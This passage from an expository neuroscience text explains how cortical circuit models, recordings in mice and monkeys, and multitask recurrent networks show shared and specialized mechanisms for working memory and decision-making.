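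The stronger module has only 11% more self-excitation but about twice as much mutual inhibition, so it protects a memory much better. Suppose both modules are storing A when a distractor sends 0.0295 nA into B. In the weaker module, A's activity subtracts about 0.015 nA from B's input, which cancels only about half of the distractor's input, and the module switches to storing the distractor. In the stronger module, A's activity subtracts about 0.040 nA, which more than cancels the distractor's input, and the memory of A survives.

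For decisions, the extra structure is a disadvantage. Let $D = S_A - S_B$ be the difference between the populations. Near the balance point with equal inputs, and without noise, it follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx \lambda D, \qquad \lambda = \gamma(1-S^*)\,r'(I^*)\,J_S - \frac{1}{\tau} - \gamma r^* \approx 86.8\,J_S - 28.7 \text{ per second.}$$

The asterisks mark values at the balance point, and $r'$ is the slope of the firing-rate curve. The first term amplifies the difference, and the other two make it decay. With a structure of 0.35 nA, $\lambda$ is about 1.7 per second, so a small early difference grows by a factor of 1.7 over 300 milliseconds. With 0.4182 nA, $\lambda$ is 7.6 per second and the difference grows almost tenfold. Early evidence, including early noise, therefore affects the stronger module's choice far more than late evidence does, and the module usually settles on a choice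 before much evidence has arrived.

The median decision time falls by much less than the time constant does, partly because both modules first have to climb from rest to the balance point, and that climb depends on the tone, which is the same in both. But accuracy clearly falls, since the contrast needed for 81.6% correct choices rose steadily with structure in the simulations of Murray and colleagues.

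If $J_S$ were about 0.331 nA, $\lambda$ would be zero. Small differences would then neither grow nor decay, and the module would add up evidence much as the toy neuron does. However, it couldn't remember anything after the stimulus ended, because without noise the equations only produce memory states when $J_S$ is above about 0.346 nA. Between these two values, the module can make a choice while the dots are on the screen but loses it once they disappear. Wong and Wang likewise found that their circuit could decide with or without memory states.

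So a circuit can lose its memory and still make decisions, even though it uses the same connections for both, because memory demands more of those connections.

### Two linked modules

A single module has to compromise, but two modules can have different amounts of structure. Murray and colleagues used the weaker module for the parietal cortex and the stronger one for the prefrontal cortex, and sent the stimulus only to the parietal module. Each population excites its counterpart in the other module and inhibits that counterpart's rival by the same amount. The input to population A in the other module is therefore

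$$I_A = \tfrac{1}{2}J_S\,(S_A - S_B),$$

where $J_S$ is now the structure of the connections between modules, 0.15 nA forward and 0.04 nA back. If the two parietal populations are equally active, the prefrontal module gets no net input from them. Only the difference gets through.

In the memory task, the target activates population A in both modules, and both populations stay active after the target disappears, so delay activity alone does not distinguish the modules. Their responses differ when a distractor appears 1.3 seconds after the target. Parietal population B responds strongly, and its activity briefly exceeds that of A. Prefrontal B hardly responds, because the distractor reaches it only indirectly and A is suppressing it. When the distractor ends, feedback from the prefrontal module switches the parietal module back to the target. If the distractor comes only 100 milliseconds after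 the target, before the target's representation has settled, this switch back sometimes fails, and both modules can end up representing the distractor.

Monkey recordings show a similar difference between the two regions, but the simulated prefrontal module suppresses distractors more completely than real prefrontal neurons do. Murray and colleagues suggest that they modeled only part of the prefrontal circuit, and that other prefrontal neurons may get direct visual input.

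For decisions, they simulated a task in which a listener hears random clicks on the left and right and reports which side had more. The two rates always added up to 34 clicks per second, so 30 against 4 was easy and 18 against 16 was hard. They compared each module's firing with a running count of right clicks minus left clicks, which is what the toy neuron would compute. Parietal firing changed fairly evenly with the count, while prefrontal firing changed more abruptly near zero, where the favored side switches. The rescaled slopes near zero were 0.13 for the parietal module and 0.19 for the prefrontal one. The modules therefore differ in degree, with the parietal one more graded and the prefrontal one more categorical, as in recordings from rodents.

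In a simulated visual search, the prefrontal module also determined when the circuit responded, which happened when one of the module's populations reached 40 Hz. Prefrontal activity normally began to rise only after activity in the parietal populations had diverged, because the module received only the difference between them. When Murray and colleagues weakened the inhibition in the forward connections, prefrontal activity sometimes began to rise before the parietal populations had diverged. The circuit then responded faster but made more mistakes, some of them close to guesses.

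Even "fast" and "slow" would be poor labels for the modules, because which one is faster depends on what the circuit is doing. At rest, random fluctuations last about 438 milliseconds in the prefrontal module and 127 in the parietal one. Once a target is active, however, the prefrontal module suppresses the competing population faster than the parietal module does. The prefrontal module's stronger structure causes both effects.

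To test whether the arrangement eases the tradeoff, Murray and colleagues varied the structure of each module while keeping the total at 0.76 nA. As they moved structure from the parietal module to the prefrontal one, the circuit became able to detect weaker evidence and resist stronger distractors. A parietal module with weak structure can gather evidence for longer, and a prefrontal module with strong structure can then protect the result.

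### Removing the feedback

This benefit depends on feedback from the prefrontal module. When Murray and colleagues removed this feedback, moving structure toward the prefrontal module still improved decisions but no longer made memories more robust. The parietal module could hold a target by itself, but the next distractor replaced that target.

They describe the change as a switch from "remember first" to "remember last". Whether it counts as a memory impairment depends on the task. A monkey with this change would fail if it had to report the first spot but do well if it had to report the latest one. Miyake and colleagues measured working memory updating with a task of the second kind, in which people had to remember the latest word in each category. An experimenter who used only that kind of task might conclude that removing the feedback had improved memory.

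Removing the feedback also made decisions slower and more accurate, because the circuit as a whole had less recurrent structure. The feedback connections do the same thing in both tasks. They push the parietal module toward whichever option is ahead in the prefrontal module, which protects a correct memory but also strengthens an early lead in a decision, even though that lead might be wrong. In a standard lesion study, worse memory for the first target combined with better decisions could look like a dissociation and wrongly suggest that the feedback serves only working memory.

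Delay activity also gives little indication of where the memory comes from. Murray and colleagues found three arrangements with the same level of activity in both modules:

- Both modules have enough structure to hold a memory alone.
- Only the prefrontal module does, and the parietal activity depends on its feedback.
- Neither module does, and the memory lasts only because they keep exciting each other.

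Cutting the feedback would distinguish these cases. In the first, both modules would stay active. In the second, only the prefrontal module would. In the third, activity would die out in both. Silencing either module in the third case would also abolish the memory, so a laboratory that silenced the parietal module and another that silenced the prefrontal one might each report that it had found the memory store, even though the memory is held by the loop that the two modules form.

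### What the model assumes

Murray and colleagues designed the model with two modules. They gave the modules different structures, sent the stimulus to only one, and chose the parameters to reproduce recordings from both kinds of task. So the model can't be evidence that the brain is divided this way, or that a network trained on the tasks would develop the same division.

The model is better evidence about what a difference between regions can mean. The parietal module's weaker structure explains both why it responds to distractors and why its decision signals are graded. A theorist who assigned memory and decision-making to separate modules would need to explain each fact separately. The model shows that one parameter can explain both, although the brain could use a different mechanism.

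Parietal cortex may also contribute less to some decisions than it does in the model. Murray and colleagues discuss experiments in which inactivating it had no effect on judgments of moving dots or sounds, even though its neurons carry decision signals. They reply that visual search does depend on it, that inactivating it in rats disrupts judgments of visual but not auditory evidence, and that sensory signals may reach frontal areas by another route. These replies are reasonable, but they make the model harder to test, since the simulated circuit has no such route.

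Having only two options is less of a problem for the decision half of the model. *Dynamics of Multiple-Choice Decision Making* (2022) cites a simulation by Moran Furman and Wang in which extra alternatives make choices slower and less accurate. The paper suggests that something like the saddle point may also underlie choices among more than two options.

The limit matters more for memory than for decision-making. Winner-take-all competition helps when a monkey has to choose one direction, but it also stops a module from holding A and B together. People can remember several digits or colors at once and manipulate them, and this circuit does neither. The model therefore supports a shared mechanism for holding one item and choosing between two options, but not for everything psychologists call working memory and decision-making.

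Simulations that varied the structure of the two modules separately only partly support calling the prefrontal module "memory" and the parietal module "decision." The labels have some basis, since the prefrontal module protects memories and the parietal module gathers evidence. Changing the prefrontal structure affected resistance to distractors but had little effect on how well the circuit judged weak evidence, as one would expect from the labels. But adding structure to the parietal module made both abilities worse, so the dissociation is single rather than double, and the parietal module matters for memory as well as decisions.

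The circuit is still modular, because an experimenter can disrupt its two parts separately, with different effects. "Strong competition" and "weak competition" describe the difference between them better than "memory" and "decision", because the strength of competition also predicts the graded firing, the distractor responses and the time course of fluctuations at rest. Both modules can sustain a memory, and both take part in choosing a winner.

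### Choice without a decision area

Unlike the dots task, which has a correct answer on the screen, choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar depends on how much someone wants each. Many accounts divide such choices into stages, with one brain region evaluating the options, another comparing them, and a third selecting an action. The neuroscientists Laurence Hunt and Benjamin Hayden argue instead that many regions carry out similar computations at the same time, and that a choice emerges from all of them together.

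Mutual inhibition is central to Hunt and Hayden's account. Populations representing the apple and the chocolate can compete just as A and B do, and so can populations representing a reach to the left and a reach to the right. If each region runs such a competition over different contents, then comparison happens in many places. This fits the proposal by Cowell and colleagues that regions can differ in what they represent while performing the same operation. Hunt and Hayden also point out that activity changes more slowly in regions higher in the cortical hierarchy. The two modules in Murray and colleagues' model show the same kind of difference in their resting fluctuations.

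Some recordings fit this view. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* compares neurons in the ventral striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, with neurons in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during choices between gambles. Neurons in both areas represented the difference in value between the options, and their activity favored the option eventually chosen. These signals were slightly more common in the striatum, and the bias toward the chosen option appeared there earlier. Otherwise, the recordings showed no major functional differences. The paper treats this as tentative support for the idea that choice has no single location.

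"Tentative" is right, because a region that only received the result of a comparison could carry the same signals. In the two-module circuit, for example, the prefrontal module carries evidence about the stimulus that it receives only indirectly. Because the preference appeared earlier in the striatum, the striatum is less likely to have received it from this particular prefrontal area, but a third area could have sent it to both. To show that choice is distributed, an experimenter would have to disturb the competition in one region and find that other regions still contribute their own comparisons.

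Distributed accounts also have to explain why damage to one region affects choices differently from damage to another, which isn't obvious if the competition between options happens in every region. A gradient in structure across regions, like the difference between the parietal and prefrontal modules, is one possible explanation.

### From two modules to a whole cortex

Later models extend this idea to the whole cortex. *Energy Consumption Optimization, Response Time Differences and Indicators in Cortical Working Memory* (2024) describes a model of 30 areas of the macaque cortex. Each area uses the same kind of local circuit that Wong and Wang analyzed, and the connections between areas are based on anatomical measurements. Recurrent connections are stronger in areas higher in the hierarchy than in sensory areas.

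In the conversation with Middlebrooks, Wang explains why such models need a gradient. About 67% of the possible connections between areas exist in the primate cortex, so a signal can get from almost any area to any other in one or two steps. If all areas also had the same local circuit, it would be hard to explain why they have different functions.

Wang's answer is a *bifurcation*, which The Transmitter's *the missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* defines as a small change in a parameter that suddenly produces a new behavior. The single module has one at a structure of about 0.346 nA. It can hold a memory just above that value but not just below it. If structure increases gradually across the cortex, it may cross such a threshold at some location, and only areas on one side of that boundary will sustain memories. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcation in space*,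 conclude that a distributed representation is compatible with functional specificity. Their models of mouse and monkey cortex predict that activity during working memory should change most slowly in the areas near the boundary, so the time constants should rise and then fall along the hierarchy.

This partly answers the complaint that the modules were there from the start. Modelers still choose the gradient, but the boundary results from the dynamics. Wang goes further and says working memory does have a module, in the sense that some areas sustain it and others don't. On this view, a module can consist of the same kind of circuit as its surroundings.

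However, Wang speculates that the boundary of such a module could shift with the demands of a task, so an area might belong to the working memory module in one experiment and not in another. Decisions could also have their own boundary. In a single module, winner-take-all competition begins at a slightly lower structure than memory does, so a gradient could leave a narrow band of areas that can reach a decision but not maintain it. Long-range connections might then let those areas maintain decisions, just as they let two modules that are each too weak to remember anything sustain a memory together.

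## Shared neural populations in mice and monkeys

Murray and colleagues designed the circuit they analyzed, so they knew what each population did. In live animals, researchers start from recordings of a few hundred neurons, most of which respond at several points in a task. To find out whether remembering and choosing share a mechanism, they have to compare patterns of activity across all the recorded neurons.

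### Neurons that respond to combinations

A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to a combination of task variables, such as the pitch of a tone and the movement the animal is about to make. The two-unit network that stored $a$ and $b$ is a simple example of linear mixing, because each unit carried a sum or difference of the two numbers. In nonlinear mixing, a neuron's response to one variable depends on the value of another. For example, it might fire for a high tone only if the previous tone was also high.

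Some tasks are impossible for a simple readout without nonlinear mixing. Suppose an animal hears two tones and should lick a spout only if they match. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 for a high tone and −1 for a low one. If every neuron mixes the tones linearly, any weighted sum of their activity has the form

$$w_a a + w_b b + c.$$

The sum has to be positive when the tones match and negative when they don't. Adding its values for high-high and low-low gives $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. Adding its values for high-low and low-high also gives $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, however many neurons there are. A single neuron that responds to the product $ab$ solves the problem.

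*Neural population coding* notes that when neurons respond to diverse nonlinear mixtures of variables, their activity spreads over more dimensions, which lets other areas extract many kinds of information with simple weighted sums. Mixed selectivity is therefore useful to the animal, but it makes neurons harder to label, because a neuron that responds during both memory and choice might contribute to one shared computation or to two separate ones.

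### Testing a decoder in a second task

To tell these apart, researchers look for directions in activity space. They train a decoder, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the results and predicts "high" or "low" from the sign of the total. The weights define a direction. Researchers then test the decoder, without retraining it, in another task or at another time. If it still performs better than chance, the directions in the two situations overlap.

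In the two-unit network, a decoder trained to read $a$ could not read $b$, because $b$ changes activity only along the perpendicular direction. Cross-task decoding can therefore distinguish separate codes in the same neurons from a single shared code.

Researchers can also train a decoder in each situation and measure the angle between the two sets of weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{w}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_2\rVert}.$$

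An angle of 0 degrees means the directions are identical, and 90 degrees means they don't overlap. A statistically significant overlap can be quite small. With 500 neurons, two random directions usually fall within about 5 degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 75 degrees would be clearly significant. But a direction at that angle captures only about 7% of the variation along the other one ($\cos^2 75° \approx 0.07$).

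### One memory code for a tone and a plan

In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice on the matching task. The mice heard two tones, each high (14 kHz) or low (3 kHz) and 0.3 seconds long, with a one-second delay after each. They then had to lick if the tones matched and hold still if they didn't. They responded correctly on 76% of trials. A mouse had to remember a tone during the first delay, but by the second it could already know the answer, so it only had to remember whether to lick.

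The preprint describes 515 neurons from the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and 241 from the posterior parietal cortex of four. In both regions, a decoder trained to identify the first tone while it played could also identify the second. The decoder worked even when the mice listened passively with the spout out of reach.

During the delays, a decoder trained on prefrontal activity to tell whether the remembered tone was high or low could also tell whether the mouse was about to lick, and a decoder trained to predict licking could also identify the tone. The codes for tone and licking overlapped less in the parietal cortex. Mice performed better in sessions where the two codes overlapped more in the prefrontal cortex.

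Osako and colleagues conclude that this prefrontal code serves one operation, maintaining information, regardless of what the information is. That would be a kind of specialization that Cowell and colleagues' proposal doesn't emphasize, since they expected regions of the visual pathway and hippocampus to differ mainly in what they represent.

I'm less sure that the code is independent of content. A tone decoder can predict licking only if each tone corresponds to an action, and in every mouse, "low" corresponded to "lick". Osako and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. The mice first practiced only with low-low and low-high pairs, so a low second tone meant they should lick. Perhaps a low tone still made them slightly more inclined to lick, and the shared direction represented this inclination in both delays.

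The study's controls provide evidence against a simple preference for one tone or an effect of the licking movement, but a learned inclination to lick is harder to rule out. If the shared direction carries this inclination, stronger "low" activity in the first delay should make mice lick more often whatever the second tone is. It should instead make them more accurate if the direction only stores the tone.

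In the study's preprint, two of the three parietal clusters also distinguished lick from no-lick trials during the second delay, so parietal neurons carried the planned action as well as the tone. They shared a code between tone and plan less strongly than prefrontal neurons did. *Nature Neuroscience* published the study in August 2026, and the announcement from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described a sharper contrast, reporting that parietal neurons appeared to store only the tone while a prefrontal cluster switched from the tone to the planned action.

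### Whether the neurons form clusters

A shared direction could involve nearly every neuron or mostly a specialized group. To find out which, Osako and colleagues described each neuron by 16 numbers, its average activity in four periods of the task for each of the four pairs of tones. They measured the angles between each neuron's responses and those of the three neurons with the most similar responses. The angles differed from those in simulated data without clusters, so the neurons' responses weren't a random mixture.

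Next, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the neurons as samples from several overlapping distributions. The best models had four clusters in the prefrontal cortex and three in the parietal cortex, according to a score that penalizes extra parameters. One prefrontal cluster distinguished the tones mainly while they played. Another distinguished the tones during the first delay and the actions during the second. The clusters were not in separate locations, and their neurons' electrical signals did not differ in shape.

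This is some of the clearest evidence for specialized neurons within one area. The separation was incomplete, though, because another prefrontal cluster responded to both the tones and the planned action. A mixture model can also fit a continuous but irregular distribution best with several clusters, so the best-fitting number of clusters doesn't prove that there are gaps between them.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a much larger analysis by Posani, Wang and colleagues, found little clustering of this kind among more than 14,000 units in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, responses within each region did not form distinct groups, except in primary sensory areas. Groups of similar neurons appeared only when the researchers compared regions with each other, which suggests specialization across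 the cortex as a whole.

The two studies may disagree because of their tasks. The mice in the larger dataset turned a wheel to move a picture to the center of a screen, so the picture's position determined which way they should turn. In the tone task, the same first tone could lead to either response. Osako and colleagues suggest that combining inputs in this way makes neurons more likely to form clusters. That is plausible, but the studies' analyses also differed. The best test would be to record the same neurons during both tasks.

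Even well-defined clusters might not be necessary for the behavior. Osako and colleagues tested this only in artificial networks, by silencing clusters of units. They trained 20 networks of 450 units each to do the tone task, with 389 of the units in each network also learning to copy recordings from the sound and memory clusters. Silencing the sound units impaired performance during the tones, and silencing the memory units impaired it late in the delays. Silencing a cluster did not impair performance when that cluster was not in use.

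The other 61 units could have learned to do the work, so the result isn't trivial. But the networks copied a division of labor that the researchers had already found in mice, so they show that such a division is sufficient for the task, not that mice depend on it. According to the MIT announcement, the researchers planned to inhibit the clusters in mice in future work. Because the clusters are intermingled, this would probably require controlling selected cells with light rather than silencing a whole patch of cortex.

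### Three tasks with parts in common

Osako and colleagues mostly compared periods within one task, while *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks. Two monkeys saw pictures that varied in color between red and green and in shape between a "bunny" and a "tee". The monkeys reported either the color or the shape by looking toward a corner of the screen.

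| Task | Feature | Correct eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| C1 | Color | Green: upper left; red: lower right |
| C2 | Color | Green: lower left; red: upper right |

C1 therefore combines the color judgment from C2 with the eye movements from S1. If the brain builds tasks from reusable parts, C1 should share its color code with C2 and its response code with S1.

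Tafazoli and colleagues recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys and 601 in four other brain areas. Individual neurons in every area had mixed selectivity. In the prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on color in task C2 could identify color in task C1, and vice versa. The monkeys made different eye movements in the two tasks, so a shared movement can't explain this result.

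The color code transferred more weakly between tasks in the frontal eye fields, the parietal cortex and the anterior inferior temporal cortex, a visual area. In the striatum, it didn't transfer significantly, although a decoder trained within a single task could identify the color. These areas represented the same information differently, and a map of where color can be decoded wouldn't show this specialization.

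The response code transferred between the S1 and C1 tasks in all five areas. This is weaker evidence of a reusable decision process, because the monkeys made the same eye movements in both tasks. Any area that received a copy of the movement command would show the same transfer.

During C1, color information appeared in the shared color direction about 63 milliseconds before response information appeared in the shared response direction. From trial to trial, the strength of the color signal predicted the later response signal along the upper-left to lower-right axis but not the other axis. In C2, it instead predicted the response signal along the axis used for that task. So the color code stayed much the same while the task determined which response it led to.

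The monkeys got no cue telling them which task was next. The task changed once they reached at least 70% correct, and the response axis always changed with it. They quickly recognized C2 because it was the only task on its axis. When the other axis returned, they had to learn from rewards whether shape or color mattered.

To track what the monkeys believed, Tafazoli and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish S1 from C1 using prefrontal activity before each picture appeared. They applied it to C1 blocks in which the previous task on the same axis had been S1. Between roughly the 40th and 110th trials, its accuracy at identifying C1 rose from 42% to 54%. Color decoding accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, while shape decoding accuracy fell from 53% to 49%. A stronger neural signal for C1 was associated with better performance and a stronger color code.

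This fits the idea that beliefs about the task strengthen the relevant codes and weaken the rest. But the changes are small, and learning could have raised both signals over the same trials without one causing the other. When the previous task on the axis had also been C1, the monkeys improved while prefrontal color decoding hardly changed, from 63% to 62%, so something else must have contributed to the improvement in those blocks. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest it might be the stronger color information they found in the frontal eye fields.

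One of the shared directions represents a color category and another represents an eye movement. Choosing depends on how the brain translates the category into the movement, which changes with the task, so no shared direction is a good candidate for "decision-making" by itself.

### Remembering a place and preparing to move

Shared movement is a particular problem in studies of spatial memory. If a monkey remembers a spot and then looks at it, neurons that seem to store the location might instead be preparing the eye movement. To address this, Park, Holmes and Snyder (2025, *Compositional architecture*) gave monkeys a "look" task, in which they had to move toward the remembered location, and a "no-look" task, in which they had to avoid it.

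Prefrontal activity still represented the location in largely the same subspace, and it represented the identity of the task in a perpendicular one. This is good evidence that the shared code was for the location rather than the upcoming movement. It also shows one way to reuse a memory while keeping track of what it is for, since the task signal can change without altering the location signal.

Other prefrontal recordings separate memory from preparation more directly. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* reports that one population of mixed-selective neurons in monkeys forms two subspaces, one for memory and one for preparation, which hold largely independent information. Information in both subspaces was weaker when the monkeys made errors. This arrangement is much like the one in the two-unit network.

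Timing could explain why this differs from the mouse results, where a remembered tone and a planned action shared a direction. Once a mouse has compared the tones, it no longer needs to remember the first one, so the plan can replace that memory without interference. An animal that has to remember a target while preparing a movement needs to keep the two signals separate.

In *Shared and distinct cortical mechanisms for working memory and decision-making*, Seo, Lee and Shanna Murray compared memory and choice in three tasks. (Shanna Murray was not an author of the two-module circuit model.) In one task, monkeys remembered the location of a cue and looked there after a delay. In another, they searched for a visual target. The third was matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same option and the other wins if they choose differently. A player can therefore benefit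 from remembering earlier choices and results.

In the lateral intraparietal cortex, signals for the monkey's next choice were correlated across all three tasks. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, they were correlated between the cued-memory and search tasks, but not between either of these and matching pennies. Signals for the monkey's *previous* choice didn't match the working memory signals in either area, and they also didn't match between search and matching pennies. Remembering a past choice and remembering a planned one seem to use different codes, though both involve keeping a location in mind.

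Here the parietal code was more general, whereas the mouse study and the three-task study found more sharing in the prefrontal cortex. I think much of this difference comes from what the neurons encoded. In the parietal cortex, Seo and colleagues found sharing for upcoming eye movements, and Tafazoli and colleagues found a shared response code. Sharing was greater in the prefrontal cortex for color and for the overlap between a tone and a plan, so calling one area the "shared workspace" would leave out this difference.

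In the prefrontal cortex, signals for previously *rewarded* choices correlated with working memory signals from the cued-memory task, linking memory with the evaluation of earlier choices. Seo and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex helps turn past choices and their results into a new decision, which the parietal cortex then holds until the monkey acts. Both areas would then contribute to choosing and remembering, but at different stages.

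### Decision signals across the mouse brain

Recordings from a few chosen areas can't show how widespread a signal is, so the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, trained 139 mice in 12 laboratories on the wheel-turning task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting recordings from 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single, well-isolated neurons.

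Information about which side the picture was on appeared first in classical visual areas and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. The mouse's choice could be decoded from more regions than the picture's side could, including regions in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, far from the frontal areas that psychologists usually associate with decisions.

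However, a region that carries a choice signal might not help make the choice. Meshulam and colleagues looked for choice signals in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, when the brain was already preparing the movement. They found activity related to upcoming actions almost everywhere. When choosing "left" means turning a wheel one way, a decoder can't easily separate making the decision from preparing the movement.

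Decoders also fail to separate variables that tend to occur together. The mice were right on about 81% of trials, so a region that represented only the choice would still let a decoder guess the picture's side with about 81% accuracy. The researchers therefore also compared trials that differed in only one variable. With choice and other variables held constant, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished the picture's side in the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared.

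Video can help separate decisions from ongoing movement. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) used videos of mice during a decision task to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons. Movement signals differed between areas and were stronger in those closer to the muscles. This is also specialization, but testing only whether each area contained a movement signal would make the areas look uniformly involved.

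Another reason for doubt, besides movement, is that silencing a region with decision signals sometimes has little effect on behavior, as with the parietal cortex in the dots task. Other regions may be able to do the same work, or the signal may have been a copy that the brain didn't use.

### Silencing cortex during a delay

Osako and colleagues silenced whole regions in mice, but not individual clusters. Silencing either the prefrontal or the parietal cortex generally made the mice less accurate in the tone task, though silencing the parietal cortex early in the first delay did not. Both regions therefore matter for the task, but not necessarily for memory specifically, because the same mice might have failed on any task that needed attention or a choice.

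In *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory*, Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel (2022) included a comparison task to deal with this. Mice watched a series of striped patterns separated by gray screens, and licked for a reward. In the memory task, they had to lick only if a pattern tilted in the opposite direction to the previous one. In the discrimination task, they had to lick for any tilted pattern, whatever came before it. The delays, rewards and movements were the same in both tasks.

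Each extra second of delay increased mistaken licks by about 12 percentage points in the memory task, but longer delays did not increase them in the discrimination task. The researchers then silenced one visual, premotor or somatosensory area at a time in nine mice, using light to activate inhibitory neurons. The silencing began when a pattern disappeared and lasted about half a second.

Silencing any of the visual or premotor areas increased errors in the memory task but had no significant effect on the discrimination task. Silencing the somatosensory area, which handles touch, had no significant effect on either task. During the memory task, the mice still responded normally to an unrewarded pattern that didn't require memory. A general loss of attention or motivation would probably have affected those trials too.

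This is much better evidence for distributed memory than decoding alone. It also shows specialization, since touch cortex didn't contribute measurably. But the areas that did contribute weren't dedicated to memory, since silencing visual areas while a pattern was on the screen made mice miss rewarded patterns in both tasks. And because the silencing during the delay began at its start, some of the damage might have been to storing the pattern in memory rather than keeping it there.

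Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel also recorded neurons in a visual area called AM and a premotor area called M2. The three directions along which average activity varied most accounted for 83% of the variation in AM and 78% in M2, but activity along these directions was indistinguishable between the memory and discrimination tasks. Most of the activity that could have been mistaken for working memory therefore reflected something both tasks had in common, such as timing or expecting a reward.

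The memory was in smaller signals spread across many neurons. A decoder could identify the previous pattern from activity during the delay 84% of the time. A decoder was still right 68% of the time after the researchers removed the 100 directions of activity with the most variance, which contained 95% of the total. Mice were also more likely to respond incorrectly to the next pattern when the neural signal for the previous one failed. The signal was largely absent in the discrimination task, where the mice didn't need the memory.

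Finally, the researchers silenced one of the two areas while recording the nerve fibers that the other area sent to it. Silencing either AM or M2 disrupted information about the previous pattern in the fibers from the other area, but didn't significantly change the fibers' average activity. The memory therefore depended on communication between the areas, much as the two modules in the circuit model could sustain a memory together.

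The areas contributed differently to working memory, though. After the researchers silenced M2, the memory signal from AM recovered within about 1.6 seconds, and the mice made extra errors only after short delays. After they silenced AM, the signal from M2 didn't recover, and errors increased after both short and long delays. Testing only long delays might have suggested that working memory depends on AM and not M2.

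## Artificial networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Training a monkey on a handful of tasks can take months, so nobody has recorded the same neurons during twenty tasks. The experiment is easy with an artificial network, where the experimenter can read the activity of every unit, silence any group of units, and start again with a fresh network. The network can also start without any division into parts, unlike the two-module circuit that Murray and colleagues built, so a division that appears later results from training.

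In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues trained single networks on 20 tasks to see whether tasks thought to require the same function would share units. Much of the later work uses their tasks or measures.

### Twenty tasks for one network

The main network had 256 recurrent units and three kinds of input. The first was a fixation signal, and the network had to wait while it was on and respond when it went off. The second was the stimuli, carried by two rings of 32 units each. Each ring represented a direction on a circle for one kind of information, or modality, such as motion or color. The third was a set of 20 rule units, one for each task, and exactly one was on throughout a trial. Another ring of 32 units gave the direction of the network's response.

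| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond toward a stimulus: at once, after a signal, or from memory |
| Anti | 3 | The same, but in the opposite direction |
| Decision | 5 | Compare two stimuli shown together and respond toward the stronger |
| Delayed decision | 5 | The same, but with a delay between the two stimuli |
| Matching | 4 | Respond or hold still, depending on whether two successive stimuli match |

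In some decision tasks, both modalities were present and the network had to ignore one. These are called context tasks because the rule determines which modality is relevant.

The training algorithm adjusted all the network's connections to reduce the squared difference between its output and the correct output. Trials of all 20 tasks came in random order. This procedure did not reward the network for forming separate parts, and the rule units did not encode which tasks were similar. Yang and colleagues had to present the two simplest context tasks five times as often as the rest. Otherwise, the network added the two modalities together regardless of the rule, which was enough to get about 75% of those trials right.

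### Fractional task variance

To find out which units a task used, Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity depended on the stimulus. They switched off the random noise inside the network, ran the task with many different stimuli, took the variance of the unit's activity across stimuli at each moment, and averaged over the trial. The result is the unit's *task variance*, TV. They compared two tasks, A and B, with the *fractional task variance*:

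$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_A - \mathrm{TV}_B}{\mathrm{TV}_A + \mathrm{TV}_B}.$$

If a unit's activity is 0, 2, 4 and 6 for four stimuli in task A, and 2, 2, 4 and 4 in task B, the variances are 5 and 1. The FTV is then 4/6, or about 0.67, so the unit is mainly involved in A. A value of +1 means that the unit responds to the stimulus only in A, −1 means only in B, and 0 means equally in both.

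A unit that fires at the same rate for every stimulus has no task variance, even if the network can't perform the task without it. Task variance therefore identifies the units that carry information about the stimulus. Testing whether the network can perform the task without a unit requires silencing it.

The distribution of FTV across units was lopsided for a simple decision task and its delayed version. The delayed task used every unit that the simple one used, plus some extra units. This network therefore compared a stimulus with a remembered one largely by using the units that compared two visible stimuli. Another pair of tasks, a simple decision and an Anti task, had almost no units in common.

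FTV is calculated one unit at a time. In the two-unit network that stored $a$ and $b$, suppose that only $a$ varies in the memory task and only $b$ in the dots task, both by the same amount. Each unit then has equal variance in the two tasks and an FTV of 0, which looks like complete sharing, even though the values along the two diagonal directions would be +1 and −1. Yang and colleagues rotated their network's activity at random, which leaves the geometry of the whole population unchanged. The FTV distributions changed clearly, so the specialization they had measured was aligned with individual units.

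### Clusters and what silencing them did

Yang and colleagues then grouped units that had similar variances across all 20 tasks. The main network contained about a dozen clusters, most of which were used in several tasks. When they silenced one cluster, performance fell mainly on the Anti tasks. Two other clusters were important for decisions, one for each modality. Another was active both in the delayed decision tasks, which test working memory, and in the simple decision tasks, which don't.

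In the two context tasks, one group of units was active when modality 1 was relevant, a second when modality 2 was relevant, and a third in both cases. Silencing the first group abolished performance on the first context task but spared the other decision tasks, and silencing the second group likewise abolished performance on only the second context task. This is a double dissociation between two tasks that psychologists would both class as decision-making, so a dissociation between tasks should not automatically be labeled a dissociation between cognitive functions. It arose because the first two groups inhibited each other and the rule signal for one context task suppressed the group for the other, so each group controlled whether one modality got through. The third group compared the stimuli, and silencing it impaired all the decision tasks.

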